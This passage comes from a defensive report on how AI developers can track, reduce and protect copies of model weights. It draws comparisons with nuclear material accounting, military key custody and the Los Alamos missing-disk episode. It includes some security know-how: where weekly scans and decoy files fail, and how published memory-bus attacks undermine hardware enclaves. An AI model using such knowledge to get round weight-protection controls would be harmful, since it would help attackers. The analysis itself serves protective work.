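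The labels used for tracing spread too far. An evaluation program reads a terabyte of weights and saves a 10 KB table of scores, which then carries the same label as a complete copy. A spreadsheet that uses the scores would get the label too. The team can ignore small outputs if it tracks their total size over time. Tracing also fails on machines that don't run the tracing software, and it can miss fast transfers between accelerators, which often bypass the operating system.

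Some companies trace data through their data platforms instead. Meta does this on a very large scale, though to protect users' personal information rather than model weights. Meta (2025) describes tracing the religious views that people enter in Facebook Dating. Its tools analyse program code to predict where data could go, but this produces false alarms for code that never runs. Another tool, Privacy Probes, compares the data entering and leaving in a sample of real requests.

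If the two datasets are identical, or one contains the other, the tool records a high-confidence match. If a program has transformed the data, for example by turning a list of religions into a count, the comparison fails, and the tool keeps the link as a low-confidence one for people to review. Similarly, the tool would easily match an exact copy of a model's weights but would leave a quantized copy for human review.

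The system also covers AI models, using the settings of training jobs to trace which data went into which model. Meta has built tracing into widely used software such as PyTorch. Jha and Aydin (2026), in *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, describe a graph with billions of links across Meta's web, data warehouse and AI systems. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) claims that the tracing runs continuously across the company's entire infrastructure.

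Meta can trace data at scale, but it first had to spend several years listing and labelling millions of data assets. Progress was slow when it asked each team to report its own data flows, and improved after it built the reporting into shared software libraries. An AI developer has far fewer models to track than Meta has data tables, so its task should be smaller.

Sampling is a more serious obstacle. A web service may handle the same kind of personal data millions of times, so even a small sample will soon reveal the flow, but a researcher may copy a model only once. If the tracer checked 1% of operations, it would have a 99% chance of missing a copy made in a single operation. Tracing weights would therefore require recording every large read and write.

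### Marked copies and decoys

A developer can also make copies easier to trace in advance, for example by giving each recipient a slightly different version of the weights with a hidden mark. If a copy turns up where it shouldn't be, the developer can read the mark to learn which recipient's version it came from. In the worked example, clouds A, B and C would each get their own mark. Their copies would no longer share a root hash, so the developer would need three manifests instead of one.

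Marks are also useful inside the company. If the team finds an unregistered copy, they can use its mark to fill in the missing parent field. But all the servers at cloud A would probably share one mark, so the mark would identify the cloud but not the machine or the person.

Marks can survive some changes to the weights. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks remained after quantization and, in most of the models tested, after fine-tuning on two other datasets. Brown and colleagues compared marking with two other defences, which make weights harder to compress or harder to find. They considered marking the most promising because it is cheap and reasonably robust.

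Two recipients who compare their copies can see where the weights differ, and may be able to weaken the marks by averaging the two sets of weights. Marks also can't help until the developer has the stolen copy or at least access to it, which it may never get if the thief runs the model privately.

RAND's SL3 includes decoy copies, which are fake weights that nobody doing normal work should need to open, so an alarm on one deserves immediate attention. The main exceptions are backup programs and the company's own scanner, which open everything. If the team exempts those programs from the alarm, an intruder who takes over one of the programs' accounts can open a decoy unnoticed.

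A decoy file can reveal someone looking for an unregistered copy, though it can't reveal the copy itself. This is useful because an intruder may search servers that the security team has overlooked. An insider who knows which files are real can avoid the decoys, and so can an intruder who watches which files the production servers load.

### What a weekly scan misses

The chance that a scan finds a copy depends on how long the copy exists. If a scan reaches a share c of storage every T hours, and a copy exists for t hours, the chance is

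P = c × t / T, as long as t is no greater than T.

A weekly scan that covers 80% of storage would find a copy that exists for six hours with probability 0.8 × 6/168, or about 3%. This assumes that the copy appears at a random time and that the scanner recognises it. The next table compares weekly and daily scans, assuming that both always miss the same 20% of storage.

| How long the copy exists | Weekly scan | Daily scan |
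|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3% | 20% |
| 1 day | 11% | 80% |
| 3.5 days | 40% | 80% |
| 1 week or more | 80% | 80% |

Scanning more often helps find short-lived copies, but it can't raise coverage above 80% if the scanner always misses the same servers. A copy on one of those servers could stay there for years. If the missed 20% instead varied at random from week to week, a copy that lasted four weeks would escape all four weekly scans only 0.16% of the time. A team that can't scan everything each week should therefore rotate the servers it skips.

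Scans are more likely to catch repeated copying than a single copy. If a researcher makes 50 separate copies in a year, each kept for six hours and made at random times, a weekly scan has a 77% chance of finding at least one. If the scan always runs on Sunday night and the researcher works on weekdays, the chance may be zero. Scanning at unpredictable times avoids this.

With continuous logging, the chance of detection doesn't depend on how long a copy exists, because copying leaves a record whether the copy lasts six hours or six minutes. Suppose the logs cover 80% of storage and the team's rules recognise 90% of unapproved copies. The chance of detection is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, compared with 3% for the weekly scan. Logging can also alert the team within minutes. A weekly scan finds a long-lived copy three and a half days after it appears, on average, and a thief with a fast connection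 could have sent it elsewhere by then.

Logs don't show copies made before logging began, or copies whose records the company has since deleted. A new inventory therefore needs at least one thorough scan to find old copies, even if it relies on logs for new ones.

Using both methods also lets the team estimate how many copies it has missed. Suppose a scan finds 40 unregistered copies, a log search finds 30, and 24 appear in both results. The team has found 46 copies in total. If the methods are independent, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, which leaves about four undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because a server that the scanner can't reach often sends no logs either.

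## How can the number of copies be cut, and how much risk does that remove?

Once a search has found the unregistered copies, the security team has to decide which copies the company needs. It can delete the others and change the company's systems so that they make fewer new copies. It can also encrypt copies, which leaves the number of files unchanged but lowers the number a thief could use.

### Sending the work to the weights

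A researcher who wants to test a checkpoint normally copies it to a convenient machine. Under central storage, the weights stay on one cluster and the researcher's code travels instead:

1. The researcher writes the test and submits it to the cluster that holds the weights.
2. A colleague or an automated check looks for code that would write the weights somewhere else.
3. The cluster runs the test on the copy it already has.
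4. A filter checks the size of the results and sends back the scores.

With this arrangement, nobody would have had a reason to make C6, the researcher's copy in the worked example. But labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The speaker expects labs to scale this back.

A stricter version doesn't let users submit code. They can send prompts and get answers, or send a fine-tuning dataset and get the name of the new version, which stays in central storage. They can't copy the files, but an attacker can still train another model to imitate the answers, a technique called distillation. In *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggest returning only the most likely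 next tokens instead of a probability for every token, adding noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. They consider distillation an open problem for many uses.

Some research is hard to do through an interface. Suppose a researcher wants to study one layer's internal state, which has 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, for each of a million tokens. That is about 33 GB. Under the strictest limit that Nevo and colleagues suggest for SL3, 400 KB per hour, the download would take more than nine years. The analysis therefore also has to run on the cluster that holds the weights, and only its conclusions leave.

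### Fewer caches, shorter lives and fewer sites

Disk caches are the easiest large group of copies to remove. In the illustrative fleet of 10,000 servers, streaming weights from object storage straight into accelerator memory would eliminate the disk caches and the copies in host memory, reducing the number of physical copies from 30,012 to 10,012.

This makes restarts slower. If the whole fleet went down, the servers would have to fetch 10,000 TB over the network, which takes almost three hours if the storage service can deliver 1 TB per second. Restarting a few servers is much quicker, because running servers can send them the weights directly. Engineers also have to turn off features that automatically write memory to disk. For example, many systems save a crashed program's memory for debugging, and that file may contain the weights.

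Expiry dates limit how many scratch copies pile up. The average number of copies equals the rate at which people make them times how long each one lasts. If researchers make 20 copies a week and never delete any, there are 1,040 after a year. If the storage system deletes each copy after two weeks unless its owner renews it, there are about 40. Expiry dates work only where the storage system enforces them, and a copy of a file usually gets a new expiry date. Some storage services also keep deleted files for a recovery period.

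Reducing the number of sites and partners is harder, because business considerations favour having more of them. In the personal newsletter *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. She points to the growing mix of chips that developers use, and to a US policy of exporting complete packages of hardware, models and software to allied countries. If those packages include frontier models, the models' weights will be in more countries.

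When a company leaves a site, the administrators, contractors and network connections there can no longer expose the weights. If it keeps the site but removes half the servers, all of those people and connections remain a risk.

### Making copies useless without a key

A developer that can't reduce the number of files can encrypt them and control the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for this, known as attested key release. (Pattern Labs is the former name of Irregular.) It uses confidential computing to run the model in an enclave, which even the machine's operating system can't read. The process has five steps:

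1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and puts the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage.
2. A server starts the enclave, and the hardware computes hashes of the program inside it.
3. The enclave sends the developer's key service a document with those hashes and a temporary public key, signed by the hardware.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and returns it.
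5. Only that enclave can decrypt the reply. It then decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The approved program must not itself leak the weights, so the design calls for the parties involved to audit its source code. They also need to check that the program on the server was built from that code, for instance by building it independently and comparing the results.

On recent NVIDIA hardware, the enclave extends to the GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the chips encrypt the links between processor and GPU and between GPUs, and how each GPU proves its state before releasing its session keys.

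How well encryption protects the weights depends heavily on where the key service runs. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient choice, but then a single stolen administrator account can be enough to decrypt the weights. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper, an attacker with such an account finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key's access policy and decrypts them. Running the key service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer has to build and protect it. A third option is to generate the key inside the enclave and never let it out. The paper interprets RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this, although it is difficult in some current enclaves because they have no permanent storage.

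Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights. This log is valuable for an inventory because it records each machine that could turn an encrypted file into a usable copy. In the illustrative fleet, the encrypted files in storage and on disks would matter much less, and the log would list the 10,000 servers that had opened them.

The log records when a copy became usable but not when it stopped being usable. A developer could fix that by requiring each enclave to renew its permission daily and erase its weights if refused. The key service can enforce this because it releases the key only to approved programs, and approval can be limited to programs that follow this rule. The log can also miss copies that running servers send directly to new ones, as Runway's do, because the new server never requests the key. For the log to include these copies,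 the sending program would have to check the new server's identity and report the transfer.

The biggest gap in attested key release is that it doesn't protect copies made before the weights were encrypted. The paper advises destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready, and warns that insecure backups can defeat the scheme. Gekker and colleagues note that current projects focus mainly on running finished models, although training also produces sensitive checkpoints. Attested key release is therefore least developed in the research systems where people are most likely to forget copies.

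### What confidential computing can withstand in 2026

Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked confidential computing fourth among their priorities for AI security. Microsoft and OpenAI are working on it for Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic for AWS. But the agenda describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Companies have no common standard for checking proofs of identity from different chips, and they don't know how to investigate an incident inside an enclave that nobody can inspect. Jain and colleagues say that most models today run without confidential computing.

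One reason is that the protection can slow servers down. Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 10–20% extra latency. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of NVIDIA's chips, reports that on the older Hopper generation, calculation-heavy work ran at close to normal speed, while work that moved a lot of data slowed down. If the protection cut the number of requests each server could handle by 10%, the illustrative fleet would need about 1,100 more servers, each with another copy of the weights in memory.

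Published attacks have also weakened the guarantee. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending enclaves, explains two, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. An attacker who watches long enough can learn which encrypted text stands for which value. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the result as a dictionary for translating encrypted text back into data, which works best when the data has few possible values.

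TEE.fail works on servers with DDR5 memory, while the earlier attacks worked only on those with the older DDR4. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) links the weakness to the industry's move from enclaves on PC hardware to whole virtual machines on server processors, which brought significant design changes. *TEE Anchor* notes that the PC version resisted this class of attack because its encryption varied with every write.

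The most serious consequence is that attackers could steal the keys hardware uses to prove its identity. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they extracted some of these keys from fully updated machines, and that attackers could use them to run AI workloads without the protections of NVIDIA's confidential mode. Someone with such a key could pose as an approved server and ask for the weights, and the release log would show an ordinary request from a trusted machine. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says of one of Intel's enclave technologies that the party checking the proof can't tell that someone has stolen the signing key, so one successful attack undermines trust in other enclaves.

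A key service can limit the damage by accepting only chips on a list of those the developer knows are in its own data centres. Each chip in Keysight's example has its own key, so the service would reject a key stolen from a server the attacker bought. The attacker would then have to tamper with a listed machine.

Chipmakers don't plan a quick fix. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside what its product is meant to stop and that it won't provide mitigations. According to *TEE Anchor*, a real fix requires changes to the encryption hardware inside processors. These attacks require physical access to the machine, so they are much easier in a customer's server room than in a guarded data centre. Yet developers promote confidential computing partly as a way to put weights in customers' server rooms.

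Jain and colleagues claim that accelerators keep weights unencrypted even in confidential mode, but *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for managing fleets of confidential servers, says that the mode extends memory encryption to the GPU. The disagreement matters only if an attacker can physically read the GPU's memory. A developer worried about such attackers should confirm with NVIDIA whether the mode encrypts that memory before relying on it.

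### Scrambled memory and sealed hardware

Jain, Go and Mahajan built the CloakLM software to make stolen memory contents useless even if they are unencrypted. It loads a model's layers in random order, scatters the weights across GPU memory in 2 MB pieces, and fills the link between server and GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying over it. Only the serving software has the location of each piece.

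Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. They also tested it against Hermes, the earlier attack on traffic between a server and its GPU. CloakLM reduced the accuracy of a stolen yes-or-no classifier from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. They only emulated Hermes in software, because the real attack needs special hardware.

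CloakLM added no measurable delay once a model was running. Scrambling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra traffic slowed loading by a reported 1.1 seconds per GB. The individual measurements (9.1 seconds for 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds for 30 billion) match that rate only if each weight takes one byte. At that rate, the illustrative model of 1 trillion one-byte weights would take about 18 minutes longer to load, though loading several GPUs in parallel could shorten the delay. That might be too slow for an autoscaler responding to sudden demand.

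The defence assumes that the server's operating system is trustworthy, since an intruder there could look up where the pieces are. The researchers' test attacker rebuilt models by trying different orders of memory segments until the model gave a known answer, but a better attacker might work out from the weight values which pieces belong together. Jain and colleagues say they aim only to make theft harder, and that determined attackers may eventually find a way around CloakLM.

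The secure weight module is a more ambitious proposal that details the sealed device RAND's SL5 calls for. In Gekker and colleagues' design, it would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands. The weights would go into a write-once section of memory, and fixed pathways would keep them out of the area for inputs and answers. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations. Such a unit could contain a full copy of the weights and still be of little use to a thief who stole it.

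The full module is probably several years from production. Firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against the strongest states will alone take 18 months to four years. The slowdown of less than 10% is a target and hasn't been measured. Write-once memory would suit finished models better than reinforcement learning, where the inference servers need new weights every few steps. The module wouldn't stop distillation, because it would still have to output the model's answers.

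In August 2026, RAND proposed secure inference data centres, which would apply a similar idea to a whole building. They would strictly partition systems from one another and use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND says developers could build these centres now with proven technology. However, their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most commercial services, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer could protect a few very sensitive deployments this way while its main fleet still held thousands of less protected copies.

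### Calculating the risk

If pᵢ is the chance that a thief obtains copy i within a year, and the copies are independent, the chance that someone steals the model from at least one copy is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose a company has three guarded copies, each with a 1% chance of being stolen within a year, and five forgotten ones, each with a 10% chance. These percentages are invented. If the thefts are independent, the chance that no copy is stolen is 0.99³ × 0.9⁵, or about 57%, so the chance that at least one is stolen is about 43%.

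| What the company does | Copies left | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 43% |
| Removes two guarded copies | 6 | 42% |
| Removes one forgotten copy | 7 | 36% |
| Keeps all eight but guards the forgotten ones equally well | 8 | 8% |
| Removes all five forgotten copies | 3 | 3% |

Removing two guarded copies cuts the number of copies by a quarter but barely changes the risk. A company with a target for the number of copies could easily meet it by deleting the ones it knows best instead of the forgotten ones, which pose more risk. Guarding the forgotten copies removes most of the risk that deleting them would, so finding them matters more than whether the company then guards or deletes them.

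The assumption of independence is doubtful. Suppose the five forgotten copies are on servers with the same password, and the 10% is the chance that a thief gets it. The thief then steals all five or none, and the total risk is about 13% instead of 43%. Deleting four of the five would not reduce the risk, and deleting all five would reduce it to 3%.

If the percentage for each copy is right, shared weaknesses of this kind make the total risk lower than the formula gives, though never lower than the risk of the most exposed copy. But a team may well leave the shared weakness out of these estimates. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a thief takes over an administrator account with access to everything, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example. The total risk rises to 46% with all eight copies. It is 8% after the company deletes the forgotten ones, and still 6% with a single guarded copy.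 At that point, splitting the administrator's powers reduces the risk more than deleting copies does.

The servers in a large fleet run the same software, so halving the fleet may not halve the risk of losing the weights. If there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw in that software, 5,000 servers are as risky as 10,000. If each server instead had an independent one-in-a-million chance of losing its weights, the total risk would be about 1% for 10,000 servers and 0.5% for 5,000.

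### What fewer copies cost

Companies have good reasons to keep several copies, most obviously that one might be lost. If each site has an independent 1% chance of losing its copy in a year, a company with one copy has a 1% chance of losing the model. With two copies the chance is one in 10,000, and with three it is one in a million. A fourth copy offers almost no further protection against loss, but it adds nearly one percentage point to the risk of theft if it is as exposed as the guarded copies above. Two or three well-separated copies are therefore enough for most models. One copy should be offline, because a single event, such as a mistaken command that deletes everything, can also destroy several copies at once.

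Encryption makes such backups safer, but the company could lose the key. If the only key is inside an enclave and the company has destroyed the unencrypted weights, a hardware failure could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. To guard against this, a company can split a backup key among five people so that any three can restore it. That departs from the rule that the key never leaves the enclave, so the company has to decide whether it is more worried about losing the model or about someone stealing it.

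A company needs more than one serving site to stay available, since a power cut or network failure can shut down a whole building, but it doesn't need permanent copies at a dozen sites. It could keep encrypted files at its reserve sites and release the key only when it needs them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline by default for especially risky models. This makes theft harder but slows recovery in an emergency, because someone has to connect the service before a replacement server can start.

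Serving users from farther away adds some delay. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a data centre 6,000 km away adds roughly 60 milliseconds to a round trip. Few people would notice this in a written answer that takes several seconds, but it could matter for live speech. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list placing models closer to users as one use of confidential computing. Confidential computing may lead companies to make more copies, because each one seems less dangerous.

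The objection about research speed is harder to answer. Researchers who have to wait for approval or rewrite their tools will run fewer experiments, and some will look for ways around the rules, which could create unregistered copies. Thiergart and colleagues say that frontier developers need security standards designed with productivity in mind. A company could reasonably make central storage the fastest place to work by giving it the best hardware and the shortest queues. It can also exempt old or weak models whose theft would do little harm.

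Using several clouds gives a developer more computing capacity and a stronger position in price negotiations, and it may be the only realistic option if no single provider can supply enough chips. The developer can still keep frontier weights away from providers that it uses only for other work. Running its own key service for all of its clouds would also give it one log instead of several, but would create a shared point of failure.

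Critics of centralization could also say that it creates a single, more valuable target. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the data centres behind frontier models as an unprecedented concentration of value, because they hold weights, algorithms and training data together. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, lists both theft and sabotage among the immediate risks, and sabotage is easier if there is only one place to attack.

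The objection is weaker than it looks for theft, because a thief who has one copy of the weights gains nothing from a second. Keeping ten copies in one building therefore doesn't make it ten times as attractive, though keeping several different models there does make it more attractive. Attackers will also put more effort into the guarded copies once they can no longer find forgotten ones. But in the invented example, the risk to each of the three guarded copies would have to rise from 1% to about 17% before the company was as badly off as it was with all eight. That seems unlikely if the company spends the money it saves on guarding those three. A second site and an offline backup are the better answer to sabotage.

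### Confining weights so that outsiders can check

Governments might one day agree to limit how companies develop or use advanced AI, and each would want evidence that the others were complying. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, many possible agreements would require monitoring every running copy of a model, for instance to check that it is used only under conditions the parties have approved. This is difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to use strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre, and then to monitor that data centre closely.

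Inspectors would then have to watch a few buildings instead of searching a country. They could check each building's outside connections, examine the machines and monitor what the model does there. Enclaves could help them confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested, although Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Physical inspections can often make up for immature technology. Gekker and colleagues suggest secure weight modules for the same purpose, because a government could rely on the hardware without trusting the company that owns the model.

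A company that fears theft wants to find its own forgotten copies, but a government that intends to cheat on a treaty would make a secret copy and keep it out of the inventory. The weights would fit on a few hard drives, and inspecting the declared sites would not reveal them. Running the model for many users takes thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking AI chips through their narrow supply chain over detecting secret data centres. Chip tracking would limit how widely a government could use a hidden copy, but a single unregistered server might still be enough for a small operation.

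Confinement can't undo copying that happened before it began. It works best for a model that has never been outside the declared sites, so the inspectors would have to be in place before training starts.

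## What have inventories of nuclear material and classified items caught and missed?

AI developers have published almost nothing about how well their records of model weights work, but governments have decades of experience accounting for other things that are dangerous to lose. Nuclear plants keep accounts of plutonium and uranium, armed forces track the keys that encrypt their messages, and weapons laboratories count their classified disks.

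### The plutonium balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. One of its main tools resembles bookkeeping. A plant's operator records everything that enters or leaves an area, and at the end of each period measures what is there. The gap between the books and the measurement is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) gives the equation as

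MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the stock at the end.

In this invented example, a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 880 kg. According to the books, it should have 220 kg left. Staff measure 216 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 4 kg.

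Those 4 kg may be measurement error rather than missing plutonium. The plant handles plutonium as liquids and powders, and every measurement is slightly wrong. For plants of this type, the IAEA expects an error of about 1% (one standard deviation) when the operator closes the balance. If that applies to the 900 kg the plant received, the expected error is about 9 kg, so a MUF of 4 kg is unremarkable.

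The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The next table shows how likely plants of different sizes are to notice the theft of that much in a year. It assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and that each plant sets its alarm to give a false alarm in 5% of years without theft.

| Plutonium received per year | Expected error | Alarm level | Chance of noticing the theft of 8 kg |
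|---|---|---|---|
| 90 kg | 0.9 kg | 1.5 kg | Over 99% |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 6.6 kg | 64% |
| 900 kg | 9 kg | 14.8 kg | 22% |
| 1,600 kg | 16 kg | 26.3 kg | 13% |

The annual balance alone is therefore not enough at large plants, so the IAEA also uses seals, surveillance and interim inspections. In its glossary, the IAEA calls hiding a theft within the measurement error "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). Adding up the MUF over several periods makes such a theft harder to hide, because random errors tend to cancel out while a steady theft accumulates.

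Material in separate, identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies, is easier to account for. The material unaccounted for (MUF) should then be zero, and any other result points to a problem, such as an accounting mistake. An operator can still cheat, and the IAEA lists several methods, including using dummy fuel assemblies, falsifying records, and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

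The most serious failure involved places that had no accounts at all. Inspectors used to concentrate on the facilities that countries had declared. Then the IAEA learned that some countries had undeclared material and activities at other locations, which the declared facilities' accounts could not have revealed. In 1993 it started a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A weight inventory could fail in the same way if a company checked only the servers already on its list.

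### A copied file leaves no gap

The same equation works for copies of weights, at least as arithmetic. Suppose a company starts the month with six stored copies, makes two more and deletes one. The inventory lists seven copies and a scan finds all of them, so the balance is zero. There is no measurement error, because each copy either matches its recorded hash or doesn't.

An inventory of model weights can balance at the end of the month even if someone sent a complete copy to a server abroad on the second day. Stealing plutonium removes it from the site and lowers the closing measurement, but stealing weights normally leaves the original file where it was. A balanced count shows that the company still has all its copies, but it doesn't rule out that someone else has one too.

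Copying weights is also easier to hide from an inventory than stealing plutonium. A plutonium thief needs a dummy assembly, a false record or a large measurement error to hide the missing material. Copying weights to an outside machine leaves nothing missing, so the thief doesn't need to tamper with the inventory.

An unregistered copy inside the company would show up as a surplus, for example if an inventory found eight copies when only seven were recorded. In IAEA terms, the material unaccounted for (MUF) would be −1, which is called a "gain". A gain at a plutonium plant may just be measurement error, but a gain at an AI company means that somebody made a copy without recording it.

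### Counting cryptographic keys

Cryptographic keys are a closer comparison to model weights than plutonium is, because a copy of a key works as well as the original. The US armed forces call their keys and encryption devices COMSEC (communications security) material. For much of the Cold War, keys came as printed lists or cards, which people could count.

Every COMSEC (communications security) account has a named custodian. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a copy of an inspection checklist for US defence sites, still calls for a person "appointed in writing" to hold the account or to sign for material on loan from another one. The U.S. Army's instructions for older accounting software require the custodian to enter each new item's short title, edition, quantity, first serial number and accounting code, but make the location optional. An inventory of model weights would be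 of little use without locations, though leaving them out may be tolerable when a custodian keeps everything in one safe.

Under one set of rules for military communications stations, the incoming supervisor and a witness count all the material at every change of shift. They check opened key packages page by page, and both sign the inventory sheet. There are also periodic comparisons with a central office's records and full counts by auditors.

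The most sensitive items also require two people whenever anyone handles them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 33-211, Communications and Information Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) applies this rule, called two-person integrity, to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them. The U.S. Navy's manual for key accounts, *EKMS-1E* (2017), warns that people who depart from its procedures could be prosecuted under the espionage laws.

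These rules are good at detecting missing objects. If a page disappears from a package, the next shift should notice within hours, and investigators will know which two people last confirmed it was there. This deters people from taking originals and catches careless handling early.

John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, got around such controls by photographing key lists and putting them back, so the counts still balanced. He began selling keys to the Soviet Union around 1967, and on one ship he was the custodian of the key material. After he left the Navy in 1976, he got material from people he had recruited, including a Navy radioman. The FBI arrested him in 1985, after his former wife reported him.

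More frequent counts would not have exposed Walker, because he made copies and nothing was missing. As custodian he had a legitimate reason to open the safe, and he knew when inspections would take place. Two-person handling is a better defence because it applies during the copying, when a second person would have had to join the plot or ignore what he was doing.

Administrators of an AI company's storage are in a similar position to Walker's. But unlike photographing a page, which leaves no trace on the paper, reading a file can leave a record in the storage log, provided the administrator can't edit the log.

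### The missing disks that never existed

On 7 July 2004, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons lab, reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later, a laser accident partially blinded a student. On 16 July, the director suspended all but critical activities. According to *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office, he cited a pattern of safety and security incidents over the previous year, so the disks were only part of the reason.

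On 23 July, the Energy Department widened the suspension, halting work with such disks at all its sites until each had counted its own. Almost all the sites other than Los Alamos resumed within six weeks. Los Alamos had restarted low-risk work by mid-August, but the suspension didn't officially end until 27 May 2005.

Investigators concluded that nobody had ever created the two disks. According to a January 2005 Energy Department memo quoted in Mason's *'Missing' top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed*, staff had entered bar codes "in anticipation of the creation of disks". A group that needed 10 bar codes had received 12, according to a *Nature* news article reproduced in hywelowen's blog post *From Nature* (2005). All 12 went onto the master list, so two disks seemed to be missing when auditors counted them.

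A proper count earlier might have kept the mistake small. GAO found that the employees responsible had falsified inventory records to cover up the error. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* describes a signed inventory sheet for an inventory that never took place. The laboratory fired two employees and said it might have solved the mystery quickly without the false sheet.

Searching could not establish whether a disk had been stolen, had been lost or had never existed, because a failed search is equally consistent with all three. News reports were blaming a bar-code mix-up by mid-August 2004, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos halts work in wake of apparent security breach* (2004). But Linton Brooks, head of the agency that oversees the laboratory, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2005 that it took three investigations to convince officials and several months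 to realise what had happened.

The laboratory estimated that the suspension cost $121 million, and Brooks's agency put the upper bound at $370 million. GAO considered neither estimate accurate, because the laboratory hadn't recorded how much time employees spent on the suspension. Both estimates also include safety reviews and training, so only part of the cost can be attributed to the two bar codes.

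The costs at the other sites better indicate how much the false records cost, because those sites stopped work only to count and secure their disks and similar media. They reported $13.2 million, more than a third of it at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory. Most of these figures were estimates that GAO couldn't verify, but they suggest that each of the two false entries cost several million dollars, excluding any disruption at Los Alamos.

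The University of California, which ran the laboratory, also lost part of its management fee. The reduction was $5.1 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Slew of Safety, Security Weaknesses Found at Los Alamos* (2005), or $5.8 million according to AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks behind Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005).

### Other errors at the same laboratory

Los Alamos had made different recording mistakes before. OODA Loop (2003) describes a worker who put a security bar code on a metal hard drive carrier without looking inside. When staff later found the carrier empty, officials said they might never know whether a drive was missing. In late 2003 the laboratory lost track of ten classified disks, which staff may have destroyed without recording the destruction, according to the Los Angeles Times article *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*.

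Both mistakes could easily happen with weights, and the team would later have to investigate a copy that isn't there, with little evidence.

The laboratory responded partly by reducing what it had to count. Its security officials told GAO that they had cut classified disks and similar media from over 80,000 pieces to about 35,000 after the losses in 2003, and to 20,000 during the suspension. They moved the remaining pieces to 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them daily. In early 2005, the agency approved weekly counts instead. Brooks told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the total had fallen from over 90,000 to about 23,000. His figures may differ from the security officials' because they use different dates or definitions.

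These measures did not stop insiders from taking information. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from the laboratory in 2006. Even a small, accurately counted collection needs controls on what people with access can copy or carry out.

The inventory of ordinary equipment at Los Alamos left out items that existed, the opposite of the fault behind the 2004 search. In a statement for the 2005 hearing, Joe Barton, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, described an audit that had found 21 unauthorised sheds at the laboratory. They held millions of dollars' worth of supplies and equipment, which staff had apparently acquired by getting around inventory controls. Barton gave no total for the laboratory's equipment, so the share missing from the inventory can't be calculated from his statement.

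An auditor who only checked off the items on the official list would never have found those sheds. Someone had to start from the site and check what each building contained. Likewise, an AI company that wants to know how complete its inventory is should search a sample of its servers for weights, instead of checking a sample of inventory entries.

### Which features carry over to weights

Naming custodians would be easy to apply to model weights, since a developer could appoint someone in writing for each storage site. That person shouldn't also control the records or be able to copy weights without a second person.

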